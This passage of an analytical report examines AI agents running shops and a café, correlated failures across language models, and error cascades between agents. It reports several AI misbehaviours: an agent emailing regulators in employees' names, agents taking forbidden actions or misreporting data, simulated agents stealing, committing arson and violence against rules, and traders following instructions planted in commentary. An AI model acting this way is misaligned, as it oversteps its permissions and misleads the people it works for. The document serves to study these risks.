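Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes the decision in more detail. After Andon reminded it about the handbook, Luna first recommended a formal warning. It agreed to dismissal only after the staff prompted it further and told it that the employee had already received warnings.

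There were other grounds for dismissal. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that the employee bought snacks with the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission. Luna also once told the employee to stop leaving the shop unattended. A human manager might well have dismissed the employee sooner, but the trial does not show that Luna would have done so alone.

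Andon Labs could test this by replaying the saved history without any prompt, then with only the request to read the handbook, and then with all the prompts. If Luna recommends dismissal only in the last version, the staff's prompting determined the outcome. The wording also matters, because asking whether an employee is still a good fit is more leading than asking for a summary of the attendance record.

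So far, Luna seems more lax than harsh. The Hustle reports that it answered late arrivals with "no worries", approved days off that forced the shop to close, and offered an employee a loan. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), one worker says it was the easiest job he had ever had and calls his boss "a damn near non-entity". After the dismissal, Luna quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

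Petersson nevertheless worries that AI companies are training newer models to pursue goals more ruthlessly. One dismissal with this much human help can't show whether he is right. The staff have some protection from Luna's decisions, because Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means the trial doesn't show how people behave when an agent controls their income.

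### The shop's finances

Shortly after the shop opened, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By mid-September, the shop had about $60,000 of its $100,000 left, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate report quoted on Slashdot.

The $40,000 fall doesn't measure the shop's trading loss. Some of the money presumably went on the one-off expense of furnishing the shop and buying its first stock, and the balance may leave out large costs. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the rent is covered for three years, so the shop's balance could rise while it still loses money overall.

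Comparing revenue with model costs is more informative, because a shop that cannot pay for its AI manager also has nothing left for goods, wages or rent. A cheaper model would reduce the loss but would not bring in customers. When an *IEEE Spectrum* reporter visited, two people had come in during the first hour of the clerk's shift, and neither had bought anything.

A proper account would set sales against the cost of goods, wages, rent, model fees and the hours that Andon's staff spend helping. It would also separate the agent's work from that of its employees. The same clerk, Felix, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he does not want to leave the shop floor unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility over time off.

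### The café in Stockholm

The café that Mona runs opened in mid-April 2026. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Mona read the lease, listed the permits and deadlines in order of priority, and hired two baristas. It also negotiated well. A customer paid $952 for 300 codes for free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

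Sales in the first 14 days came to 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700. If that total includes the two deals, they made up more than a quarter of it.

Mona was worse at routine purchasing. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One delivery arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. Willison noted that it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches to replace fresh ones that kept spoiling. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

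Andon Labs believes Mona makes ordering mistakes because it forgets old orders. If so, the scaffold could show it open orders and current stock before each purchase. Claudius already had better stock records by the end of 2025, so a fix for one agent is not automatically applied to another, even when the same company runs both.

Mona also emailed city regulators in the names of two employees. If messages to public authorities had required approval, someone could have stopped these emails. Mona otherwise handled official requirements, and the café passed a labour inspection, according to Fortune (2026).

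The café's reported finances run only to May 2026. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports sales of more than $5,700 since opening and less than $5,000 left from the original budget, which The Hustle puts at over $21,000. The budget therefore fell by more than $16,000, but the lease required a $13,000 deposit. If the deposit came out of the budget, it explains most of the fall, and the café may eventually get it back. These figures do not show whether the café's sales cover its running costs.

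### Whether newer models explain the improvement

Petersson's claim that vending machines have become too easy has some support. Newer models are clearly better at running the business in Vending-Bench 2. The best scores tripled in a year, although the simulated customers became no easier to deal with.

Project Vend provides weaker evidence because so much changed at once. Claudius got new models, tools, instructions and colleagues, and its customers began losing interest in haggling. Anthropic ranks the required checks among the most effective changes and also credits better prompts.

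The timing suggests that the first new model was not enough by itself. Sonnet 4 replaced Sonnet 3.7 at the start of the second phase, and an agent running on Sonnet 4 offered a Cybertruck for $1. As late as August 2025, Andon Labs had not seen a meaningful profit from any of its agents. Sonnet 4.5 may have made a bigger difference, but it arrived alongside other changes. Newer agents could still struggle with demanding customers. The one that *Fortune*'s journalists tested in 2026 lost track of orders.

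An experiment could separate these causes by running four agents in the same weeks: the old and new models, each in the old and new scaffolds. In an invented example, the weekly results might be:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −$100 | $50 |
| New model | −$40 | $120 |

Here the new scaffold adds $150 or $160 a week, and the new model adds $60 or $70. The assessor would assign customers to the agents at random, so that one agent didn't get all the customers who play jokes, and would stop customers from switching agents. Customers could still share tricks with each other, so it would be better to repeat the experiment in several offices.

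The most promising lesson from these trials is to give agents fixed procedures, although the evidence is Anthropic's judgment, not a controlled comparison. Luna's handbook shows that writing a rule down isn't enough. Claudius was told to make its checks whenever a customer asked for a new product, but Luna had to remember that its attendance policy existed. A scaffold could count late arrivals and show Luna the rule after the third one. This would be similar to pinning, which kept rules in force after compaction in Chen's experiments.

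### How far the results apply

Andon Market had run for about 165 days by mid-September. If a given kind of failure never occurred in that time, its rate could still be as high as about 1.8% a day, assuming a constant rate and using the same 95% limit as for short tests. That would be up to about 18 failures a day across 1,000 such shops. Including the vending machines and the café adds agent-days, but those agents used different models and did different jobs, and one company designed most of the scaffolds.

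None of these businesses was compared with a similar one run by a person. New shops and cafés often lose money in their first months, so a loss alone does not show that an agent manages badly. A fair comparison would give a person the same budget, a similar location and the same help from Andon's staff. It might be cheaper to have an agent and a person take turns running one shop for a few months each, though each would inherit the other's stock and customers.

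Publicity affects the results too. A sign outside Andon Market reads "First AI run store!!!", and Axios found that some visitors had come because of the AI. According to Luna's own post, curiosity brought in some customers, but the quality of the shop will have to bring them back. An assessor can check this by counting repeat purchases and asking people at the till why they came. The publicity may also attract people who want to trick the agent, so it could raise or lower profit overall.

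Andon Labs also has an interest in how people see these trials. Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool. The company's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, describes its aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and it now offers its business platform to others. Still, it has published many embarrassing failures, admitted that Luna needed a nudge, and displayed the shop's sales on screens for visitors. It is more likely to favour striking stories than to hide failures, since a bizarre order attracts more readers than a week of correct ones.

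An operator can reduce that bias by publishing the plan before the shop opens, including the end date, the measures of success and the definition of an intervention. It should then report on every week of the trial and give an outside assessor the full logs to check how much of the work the agent did.

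## Measuring whether similar models fail together

Most of the tests described so far follow one agent at a time. They can estimate how often a shop agent breaks down, but not whether a thousand agents would break down on different days or all on the same day. Correlated failure is when several agents fail together because of a shared cause, and it can happen without any contact between them. In the first Vending-Bench, agents built on several models went wrong after a supplier gave a delivery day without an hour. If they had been running real shops that used the same wholesaler, one vague email template could have stopped many of them at once.

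*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which five fraud-detection agents are all versions of one model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the model misreads, so all five agents miss the fraud. Because the agents agree, the system reports high confidence that the payments are genuine. Claudius's AI manager, Seymour Cash, was a poor check on Claudius for a similar reason.

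### Why the average hides bad days

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. On average, ten will fail per day, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation (a measure of how far the daily number typically is from the average) is about 3, and on about 19 days out of 20, between 4 and 16 agents will fail.

The correlation between two agents' failures is

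ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is each agent's chance of failing, as in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two agents always fail together. With p at 1% and ρ at 0.1, an agent's chance of failing rises from 1% to about 11% on a day when a particular other agent fails. The standard deviation for N agents is √(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)), which gives these results for 1,000 agents:

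| Correlation between any two agents | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 |

In the last row, nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and then all 1,000 agents fail on the same day.

A correlation of 0.1 can come from very different patterns of failure. In one, no agent fails on ten days out of eleven, and on the eleventh each has an 11% chance of failing, so about 110 fail. In another, each agent has an independent 0.9% chance of failing on ordinary days, but once every 1,000 days they all fail. An owner with enough staff to restart 150 agents a day could cope with the first pattern but not the second. A 100-day trial would have only about a 10% chance of including a day when every agent fails, so the owner might not find out in time which pattern the fleet has.

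Correlation also makes short tests less informative. If agents fail independently at a rate of 1% a day, a test of 300 agent-days has a 5% chance of showing no failures. If the average rate is the same but all failures occur on one day in eleven, a one-day test of 300 agents has about a 91% chance of showing none. Testing ten agents on each of 30 separate days takes the same number of agent-days but reduces that chance to about 14%. Assessors should therefore spread their tests over many dates and situations.

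### The effective number of agents

One way to express the effect of correlation is to calculate how many independent agents would give an equally reliable average. This effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 agents with a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the effective number of agents is about 10. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 in this case.

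*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to AI traders. In a prediction market, traders buy shares in the answer they think is right, and the price combines their estimates. Ten agents, all using the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, traded on questions with one true and one false answer. The market was right 67.6% of the time, and a single agent 70.2%. The difference is within the margin of error, but the market clearly brought no large benefit. Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 40 also made little difference.

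In separate runs with four small models, errors correlated at about 0.68 between agents on the same model and about 0.40 between agents on different models. Ten agents on one model therefore count as about 1.4 independent forecasters, from 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), and ten agents on different models count as about 2.2.

Begin and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have raised the correlations. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions that many models could have picked up from the same texts. The effective number also measures the information a group provides rather than the damage it can do. If ten shop agents fail together, ten shops need help, even if the agents together provided only as much information as 1.4 independent agents.

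### Studies of shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both answered a question wrongly. (A different Kim led the study of failed program repairs.)

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
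| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. Sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points on the first. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

The baseline favours the conclusion that models share faults, because it assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. A good exam question often includes one wrong answer that attracts most people who don't know the right one. Assessors also can't use the 60% figure as the correlation in the formula for the effective number of agents, because it measures only whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, and leaves out how often only one of them is wrong.

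Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of CVs and job descriptions, then used the ratings to simulate a labour market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms chose models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked applicants randomly and independently. All the firms used the same job description, so some of these applicants may have been a poor match for it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm throughout a field makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere.

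In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested forecasts instead of exam answers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are usually 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research that Spiro cites.

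The events happened between 2019 and 2025, so the models might have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. This check would miss an outcome that only one or two of the models had learned.

A bigger difficulty is that an unpredictable event gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. If two forecasters say 30% and the event happens, both are off by 70 percentage points, even if 30% was the best possible forecast. The Metaculus crowd was much more accurate than the models, which suggests that some of the models' errors were avoidable. But the crowd could follow the news, while the models received only the question and its background, so the models may have erred together partly because they all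 lacked the same information. A fairer test would compare the correlation between the models' errors with the correlation between the errors of people given the same questions and information.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models will make the same mistakes. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together, since responses with similar structure compress better as a pair. After removing the effects of length and character frequencies, they compared this measure with the models' wrong answers on ten benchmarks.

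Pairs of models whose responses differed more in structure tended to share fewer wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average association was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but weakened to about −0.11 when the researchers used a different model to measure similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, against 12.7 for equally capable groups. The gain is small, but a fleet owner could use the method without knowing any of the right answers. Tieman and Markou left tool-using agents to future work.

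People also make correlated mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently and found that their versions often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, running 48 agent-written programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed in 429 of those cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Agents may therefore be no more prone to shared mistakes than people with similar training, but only a direct comparison could show whether this is true.

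### Possible causes

Most large models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they can learn the same errors and miss the same facts. Many companies then train their models to produce answers that people prefer, which could also push different models towards the same kind of answer.

Begin and colleagues tested the second cause by comparing versions of one model family, Tulu 3, before and after a form of preference training. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model, although the larger model also became more accurate. This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of unrelated models, because the versions differ much less. But the test compared copies of the same model, so it does not show that preference training makes different companies' models fail alike.

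Agents can also share components other than the model. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined failed agent runs from the Who&When collection. In 45% of the failures in the collection's hand-crafted part, the model provider's content filter crashed the run and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. If a fleet of agents used one summariser to condense their histories, it could drop the same spending limit from all of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that withdrawing a popular model could change the risks of many businesses at once.

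The task itself can lead different agents to make the same mistake. Many of the programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment contained the same geometrical error. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but calculated the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger. The error appeared in programs by agents from different companies and in all three programming languages. For a shop, the equivalent might be an order form on which "12" could mean bottles or cases.

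Researchers disagree about whether better models fail together more often. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that the stronger of their 12 models had more distinctive patterns of failure. The studies used different tasks and measures, and Nogueira and colleagues counted programs as failing together if they failed the same test, even if their wrong outputs differed. Neither result is a safe guide to how often the newest models would fail together when running a shop.

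### From exam questions to weeks of work

None of these studies measured whether agents fail together over weeks of running a business. An exam gives every model the same question and no history. Two copies of a shop agent will have met different customers and written different notes by day 30, so a message that misleads one may not mislead the other. Randomness in their choices also makes them act differently. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found 515 combinations of model and task in which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed under identical conditions. Correlations from exam questions may therefore overstate how often agents fail together in long runs.

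They could also be too low. An agent that writes down a false belief may keep using it for weeks, so one shared mistake could turn into many. Unusual situations also seem to make failures more alike. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs failed on the same tests more often than chance would predict, and that the excess was larger for extreme inputs, such as the largest number a problem allowed. Agents on long runs have more time to meet such situations.

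Some evidence suggests that agents built on different models make different kinds of mistake. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 131 airline-service cases in which an agent completed the task without following the proper procedure. GPT-5 most often took actions the airline's policy forbade, while Mistral Large 3 most often misreported data. These results don't rule out correlated failure, because two agents can fail on the same day in different ways.

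*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the question directly. The researchers put AI traders into a simulated market for 100 rounds. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the traders received an imperfect signal of it. With ordinary market commentary, the AI traders kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. When all of them read commentary claiming that the signal was 25–30% too high, the pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders alone.

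This shows how a shared source of information can mislead many agents at once. But the commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily the agents followed instructions in what they read. Each market contained only one AI model, and there were three runs per condition. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike and that sharing a provider made no significant difference, though seven models are too few to rule out a provider effect.

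### The missing experiment

A direct test would give many long-running agents the same shock. Each agent would first run its own copy of the same simulated shop for two weeks, with different random customers, so that the agents' histories differed as they would in real shops. The shock might then be a supplier starting to quote prices per case instead of per bottle, or the payment tool not responding for a day. Matching runs without the shock would show how many agents would have failed anyway.

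The experiment needs many different shocks because a single one can't reveal a correlation. If half the copies fail after one shock, they may each have had an independent 50% chance. But suppose one shock makes every copy fail and another makes none fail. The average is again 50%, yet the copies fail together every time. For copies of one model in one scaffold, the correlation is

ρ = Var(pₛ) / (p̄(1 − p̄)),

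where pₛ is the chance that a copy fails after shock s, p̄ is the average of these chances, and Var(pₛ) is their variance. In this example ρ is 1. If both shocks made each copy fail with an independent chance of 50%, it would be 0. With few runs per shock, chance alone makes the observed failure rates vary, so the assessor has to subtract that variation first.

Testing 20 shocks on four models in two scaffolds, with ten runs of each combination, would take 1,600 runs. If cost is proportional to the time simulated, Andon Labs' costs for a simulated year imply that 1,600 one-month runs would cost roughly $14,000 to $108,000, depending on the model. The runs without shocks would add to that, but a large model provider could easily afford the total.

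The comparisons would also show the owner what to change. If copies of one model failed together in both scaffolds but different models did not, the model would be the likely cause. If different models failed together only when they shared a scaffold, the owner should change the scaffold first. If nearly every combination failed after the same shock, the owner would need to deal with the shock itself, for example by making suppliers state the unit on every price.

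Owners of large fleets could start with their existing failure records. If 1,000 agents average ten failures a day with a standard deviation of 32, the formula for the standard deviation gives a correlation of about 0.1 between agents' failures. However, the records may not include the rare day when everything fails, and holidays or busy weekends could explain some of the variation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) develops mathematical models of failures in fleets that share a model, but does not solve the problem of estimating their key quantities from real deployments. Its figures are calculated from assumed values, so they do not predict how often such failures will happen.

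### Whether using different models helps

An owner could have several models check each decision to prevent individual mistakes. The owner could also divide the shops among several models, which limits how many shops one faulty model can stop.

Most of the evidence concerns checking, such as having several programs vote on an answer. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, having three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. One very poor program caused more than half of the failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Nogueira and colleagues found that a vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share fell to 24%.

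Adding models to a panel can mean adding weaker ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. In the main test, the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges, and the panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member. In a second test, the panel scored only 77.7%, against 84.2% for its best member. An owner who already knows which model is best may therefore get better results by using it alone. Still, a weaker model may sometimes help. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that adding the weaker Claude Haiku to a strong, varied team was associated with better results at a lower cost, but describes this evidence as exploratory.

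Different models may also coordinate less well than copies of the same model. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), six mixed teams scored an average of 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than their models did in teams of copies. The mixed teams usually did better on the basic tasks, and five of the six had nearly the same total score as their models did in teams of copies. This problem doesn't arise when each agent runs its own shop.

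The benefit of splitting a fleet across several models depends on how bad it is for many shops to fail at once. If the best model fails on 1% of days and three alternatives fail on 2%, a fleet of 1,000 agents on the best model averages 10 failures a day, while one split equally among all four averages 17.5. But a fault in one model can then stop at most 250 shops instead of 1,000. Splitting isn't worth the extra failures if each failure does the same harm regardless of how many other shops fail at the same time. It may be worth them if the agents run all the pharmacies in a region, where customers of a closed shop need another one to be open. If the alternatives are as reliable as the best model, splitting the fleet adds no failures on average.

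Using different models would not protect the fleet from a wholesaler's vague email or a shared payment tool. Cheaper kinds of variety may help with some faults. Begin and colleagues gave copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic and subject expert, and the correlation of their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. Nogueira and colleagues found that different prompting styles made almost no difference for programs, so an owner would have to test whether such variety helps on the actual job. In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) vary the method instead, using 21 agents that each build an investment portfolio in a different way, including one whose task is to differ as much as possible from the rest.

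Owners have little reason to add variety that mainly protects other people. Ross and colleagues point out that each owner will want the most capable model, even if everyone would be safer with a mixture. A shop owner with one agent cannot diversify, and may not know how many competitors use the same model. The model's provider can more easily see this shared risk, and can reduce one source of it by releasing each update to a small share of agents first.

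## Tracing how one agent's error reaches others

Suppose 30 of an owner's 1,000 shop agents fail. If a wholesaler's vague email confused all 30, the failures share a cause, and the owner should ask the wholesaler to write more clearly. But if only one agent misread the email and then told the other 29 that a delivery had been cancelled, the failure is a cascade, meaning that it passed from one agent to others. A clearer email would no longer help, and the owner would have to find every agent that had relied on the false message.

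The two can also occur together. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so when one makes a false claim, the others may be more likely to accept it.

### Four routes for a false stock count

In a hypothetical case, a shop agent types an extra zero and records 120 cartons of oat milk when the shelf holds 12. A café's agent asks whether the shop has any to spare, and the shop agent passes on the error in its reply by offering 60. The café's agent cancels its own order, and the café runs out of oat milk two days later.

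Agents can also introduce errors when they rewrite messages. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the text still answered ten factual questions. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% per rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the stylistic instructions (a humorous version, a version for teenagers) encouraged changes, so agents passing on a stock list today should lose much less.

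An error can also spread through shared records. If several agents use the same stock database, the purchasing agent reads the wrong number, "120", and skips the weekly order, while the marketing agent advertises a sale. If a newer model later takes over the shop, it will inherit the wrong number with the rest of the notes, just as some models inherited a hedge fund that was already drifting.

Orders and payments carry the error to other companies. After the shop has ordered no oat milk for a month, the wholesaler's agent may conclude that demand is falling and buy less from the producer, leaving other shops short. Reid and colleagues describe an invented case in which an error leads to too much buying instead. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". Three other agents then do their jobs properly with the number they receive: a purchasing agent rushes to buy materials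 for 105,000 units, a planning agent books overtime at the factory, and a logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses in three states.

Finally, the error can spread through prices. The shop agent wrongly classes its oat milk as overstocked and cuts the price from $4 to $3. Agents at three rival shops match the cut. If each rival sells 20 cartons a day at either price, together they lose $60 a day, although their customers save the same amount.

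Some of these routes are easier to trace than others. The number 120 appears in the message to the café and in the database, so an investigator can find it there with a text search. The same search would miss the wholesaler's smaller order and the rivals' price lists, which were affected by the number but don't contain it.

### How far one fault spreads

The usual way to describe spread is with a number that epidemiologists use for diseases. R is the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. One initial fault causes R failures, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, including the first, is

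1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

At R = 0.5, one fault leads to 2 failures on average, and at R = 0.9 it leads to 10. The table also shows how much the total varies, assuming the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events.

| R | Average total failures | Standard deviation | Chance that the first failure causes no others |
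|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | about 87 | 39% |

At R = 0.9, more than half of faults end after one or two failures, but a few very large outbreaks raise the average to 10. An owner who has seen several faults end quickly therefore can't assume that R is safely below 1. Small reductions in R also help most when R is near 1. Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the average total from 10 to 5, whereas lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts it only from 2 to about 1.7.

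If R is above 1, the formula no longer applies. An outbreak can then grow until it runs out of agents to affect or somebody stops it. But at R = 1.5, about 42% of faults would still die out by chance, so one test in which a fault dies out does not show that R is below 1.

R depends on the connections between agents as well as on the agents themselves. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled a group of agents that read each other's output in rounds, and derived the approximation

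R ≈ βρ(A) / δ.

Here β is the chance that an agent reading a false claim in another agent's output relies on it in the next round, and δ is the chance per round that an agent drops the claim. The spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how densely the agents are connected, and it equals 4 if every agent reads the output of four others. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.5, R is then 0.8. If the owner lets every agent read eight others, R rises to 1.6, even though β and δ are unchanged.

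The approximation fails for a one-way chain, such as forecasting to purchasing to planning. The spectral radius of a chain with no loops is zero, yet an error can still reach the last agent. The approximation also fails when agents almost never drop a false claim, because δ is then close to zero. In Xie and colleagues' data, the fitted value of δ was never above 0.025.

### What the logs must contain

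If each failure either started independently or had one earlier failure as its cause, R is the share of failures that other failures caused. Suppose an owner records 200 failures, of which 80 started independently and 120 came from other agents. R is 120/200, or 0.6. This matches the formula, since 1/(1 − 0.6) is 2.5 failures per initial fault, and 80 × 2.5 is 200. An early estimate will be too low because the latest failures have not yet had time to cause others.

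Deciding what caused each failure is the hard part. To do this, the owner needs a log of the sender, recipient and time of each message, along with the text in each agent's context window when it acted. For shared records, the log should show which version the agent read and who last changed it. Errors can also reach an agent through orders, payments and rival prices, so the log should include the ones it responded to.

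Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold without it. An agent that mentions the claim to reject it has not adopted it. By this rule, the purchasing agent that skips an order has adopted the false stock count even if it never writes "120".

Failures with a shared cause can easily look as if they spread from agent to agent. Suppose a faulty model update makes 100 agents fail over one afternoon, each when it places its next order. An investigator who blames every failure on the one before it would count 99 as caused by other agents and put R at 0.99. The true value is 0, and cutting off contact between the agents would not have prevented any of the failures. The log should also record model updates, scaffold changes and outside events such as a payment outage. If agents that had no contact with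 the others failed just as often, the cause was probably shared.

When the agents belong to different companies, nobody has all these records. The café can see that the shop promised 60 cartons, but not why. An owner can estimate R within one fleet, but R for a whole market may be impossible to measure unless companies share their logs after a failure.

### Planting an error on purpose

An experiment gives clearer evidence than logs because the assessor knows where the error started. Reid and colleagues suggest planting the 105K figure in an isolated copy of the system and measuring how much money the other agents commit because of it. The assessor then shows the resulting plans to a human manager and times how long the manager takes to trace them back to the wrong number.

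Xie and colleagues ran a similar test on six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did. Some of these teams included an agent that reviewed the work, so adding a reviewer does not reliably stop an error. However, the notice was in the first agent's system-level instructions, which agents have little reason to doubt. They might be more likely to question a strange stock count from another agent.

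In teams with a manager, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error that started with the manager reached every agent in both frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested this way. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. An owner who can check only one agent's facts should therefore check the manager's.

Xie and colleagues also report that correcting the error at the sixth step instead of the second raised the amount of contaminated work from 1.0 rounds to 3.9. This is a good reason to correct errors early, but it does not show that agents become more resistant to correction. A later correction leaves more time for false work to accumulate, even if the agents accept it just as readily.

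To stop errors from spreading, the paper proposes a filter between the agents. The filter splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictions back to the sender and labels the rest as uncertain. This kept a planted falsehood out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. The filter can also process old logs to trace a false claim back to its source. In a shop, it would need reliable information to check claims against, such as a physical count of the items on the shelf.

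Retesting a whole team of agents after every change is expensive. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how each agent responds to errors in its input, then combines these measurements to predict how errors will affect the team. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the real results (1 would mean the predicted order was exactly right), compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the results directly. The tests used Qwen models on knowledge and reasoning questions, so the method still needs testing on agents that buy and sell.

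*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) uses a simpler measure for chains of agents: the ratio of the false content one agent produces to that produced by the agent before it. The error is shrinking if the ratio is below 1 and growing if it is above 1. This ratio measures the size of the error, whereas R counts the agents it reaches, so an error could reach every agent in a company while shrinking from 108 missing cartons to two.

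To trace the oat milk error, the owner could copy the whole business into a simulation, change 12 to 120 in one copy, and run both copies for a simulated month. Agents act partly at random, so each version needs several runs. Any consistent difference in orders, prices or messages, even one that no text search would find, would then be an effect of the extra zero.

### Emergence World

These experiments follow one false claim through a short task. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) observed what groups of agents did to each other over 15 days. Their company, Emergence AI, built a simulated town with more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Agents could use over 120 tools to talk, trade, write, vote and commit crimes. They kept memories and labelled their relationships with one another. An agent that ran out of energy died, and recharging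 cost credits, which agents could earn, give away or steal.

Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town, each with the same ten characters, roles, rules and starting resources. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. In four towns, one model ran all ten agents. The fifth was mixed, with two agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok 4.1 Fast and three on Gemini 3 Flash. "Crimes" here means successful punches, thefts and arson attacks.

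| Model | Survivors in its own town | Crimes per 100 actions in its own town | Crimes per 100 actions in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

All the Grok agents were dead within four days, after a burst of violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but also failed to cooperate. They never cast a vote, and all of them died. The Gemini agents all survived, although they kept committing crimes until the end. In the mixed town, three of the ten agents survived. Crime there rose quickly and then levelled off, which happened in no other town.

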